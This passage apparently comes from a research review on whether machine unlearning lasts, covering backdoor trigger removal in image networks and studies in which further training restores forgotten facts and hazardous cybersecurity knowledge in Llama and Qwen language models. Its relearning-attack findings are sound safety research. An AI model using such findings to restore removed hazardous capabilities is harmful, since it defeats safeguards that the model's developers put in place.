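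In another comparison, the team combined the reconstructed triggers with sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes its gradient after a small step in the direction that most raises the loss. After retraining, the four triggers worked on 92% to 100% of pictures. This suggests that the direction of the step matters, but the starting points were not equal because one trigger still worked 42.5% of the time before retraining.

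The method did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Trigger success after retraining averaged 7.5% and was 14.3% for one trigger, although the paper's text reports an average below 4.5% on all three datasets. Clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%. Exact purification kept clean accuracy at 70.8%, and its trigger success after retraining was only 0.9%. Accurate contradicting data therefore gave a more durable repair with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

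### Forgotten photographs

Siddiqui and colleagues tested whether removal lasts for individual training examples, using the unusual airplane pictures described earlier. A network that has never trained on these pictures classifies about half of them correctly, so 50% accuracy after unlearning looks like success. For many unlearning methods, however, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% when training resumed on the remaining pictures alone. A network retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%, so the unlearned networks must have kept information about them.

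The choice of unusual pictures matters because a network can classify a typical airplane correctly without having trained on it, so high accuracy on typical pictures would not be evidence of leftover memory. In the team's experiments, the unlearning methods behaved much like retraining from scratch when the forgotten pictures were typical.

Siddiqui and colleagues report that L2 distance and linear connectivity between the original and unlearned networks both predict resistance to relearning. L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The more resistant networks were further from the original.

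They then added terms to the training objective that push the new weights away from the old ones. The resulting methods resisted relearning much better than methods that change only a network's outputs or internal representations. TAR, an existing method designed to resist tampering, added no protection when they applied it to networks after unlearning.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the team changed the distance deliberately. But pushing the network away from its old weights can raise the barrier as well as the distance, so the result does not separate their effects. The push may also force the network to retrain partly from scratch as it recovers its accuracy on the remaining pictures, which would make the removal last with or without a barrier.

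Choosing each method's settings required weighing forgetting against test accuracy. A badly damaged network can resist relearning simply because it performs poorly on everything, so a fair comparison needs networks with similar test accuracy.

### Contrary results from language models

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, found that the distance a language model moved in weight space poorly predicted whether removal lasted. They used several unlearning methods to make Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights forget facts about invented authors, then measured how much of the forgotten material returned after three kinds of further training. The table gives results for the larger model, with recovery averaged over the three tests. Higher recovery is worse.

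| Method | Distance from the original | Recovery | General performance before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (disrupts internal representations) | 1.5 | 0.284 | 0.664 |
| NPO (lowers preference for forgotten answers) | 1.5 | 0.106 | 0.663 |
| Selective pruning | 192 | 0.204 | 0.589 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 182 | 0.049 | 0.499 |
| Trained only on the retained data | – | 0.016 | 0.658 |

RMU and NPO moved the model almost equally far in weight space, but the model recovered nearly three times as much after RMU as after NPO. Selective pruning moved it more than a hundred times as far as NPO did, yet the model still recovered more than it did after NPO.

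Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between distance in weight space and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. Without the models made by the team's own method, forget-retain pruning, the correlation was −0.10. Among the remaining 3-billion-weight models it was +0.13, so distance did not usefully predict recovery for them.

Chen and colleagues propose a score based on which weights changed. Each weight multiplies one input activation. The score is high when the changes fall on weights whose inputs are active for the forgotten material and quiet for the retained material. For example, a weight of 2 whose input averages 3 on forgotten text and 0.5 on retained text has an importance of 2 × 3/0.5 = 12 for forgetting and 2 × 0.5/3, or about 0.33, for retention. The score correlated with recovery at −0.78, or −0.74 with their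 own method excluded. It separates pruning from the other methods much better than it ranks the others.

Training on retained text cannot change a weight whose input is inactive on that text, and this protects the removal from being undone. For the same reason, cue-free data could not change the shortcut's weight in the two-weight model, so the shortcut remained. The removal is less protected when the new training data include forgotten material, because that material makes the inputs active again.

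Forget-retain pruning uses this idea by setting the selected weights to zero. On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, it lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from 58.3% to 42.9%. After training on retained data, accuracy was 41.7%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 78.8% to 66.8%. RMU kept MMLU accuracy at 78.2%, but accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose from 47.9% to 55.2% after the same kind of training.

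*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the opposite relation. It compares 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a measure of structural change rather than weight distance. Versions with a larger change on the forgotten concept recovered more forgotten knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of this correlation is expected, because some versions had hardly changed and had forgotten little, so they had little to recover. But two versions with a large change on the target and a small one elsewhere regained 27 and 30 percentage points, so a large targeted change did not ensure lasting removal.

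### What low recovery can mean

The amount a model recovers depends on how much it had forgotten. A model that rises from 30% to 50% accuracy on the forgotten material recovers more than one that rises from 45% to 55%, but its final accuracy is lower. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) accounts for this by saving checkpoints throughout unlearning and comparing those with nearly equal accuracy on that material. Its method, which targets minor components of a model's internal representations, still led to less relearning on both datasets in the comparison. Durability can thus depend on which representations change, even when two models seem to have forgotten equally well.

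A relearning test also has to distinguish recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge. In one test in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), the new training data included some of the forgotten facts. The model regained little beyond those facts, so the test gave little evidence that the model had retained related knowledge. In another test in the same paper, training on data unrelated to the forgotten facts raised accuracy on them to 58%, which is harder to explain as new learning.

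Even a comparison with a model that never saw the forgotten data can give different answers on different datasets. *UNO* (2025) reports this comparison for image generators. After brief retraining on handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced the forgotten class less often than the model retrained from scratch. On CelebA faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the one retrained from scratch. The digit result suggests that unlearning had suppressed the class, beyond simply removing the memory of it.

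Moving far enough in weight space will eventually erase anything a model has learned, including what is useful. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes repeatedly mixing a model's weights with random starting weights to slow relearning. If each round kept 90% of the current weights, about 35% of the original contribution would remain after ten rounds. With enough rounds, the result is equivalent to a new random network, so the method has to balance this mixing against its other training objectives.
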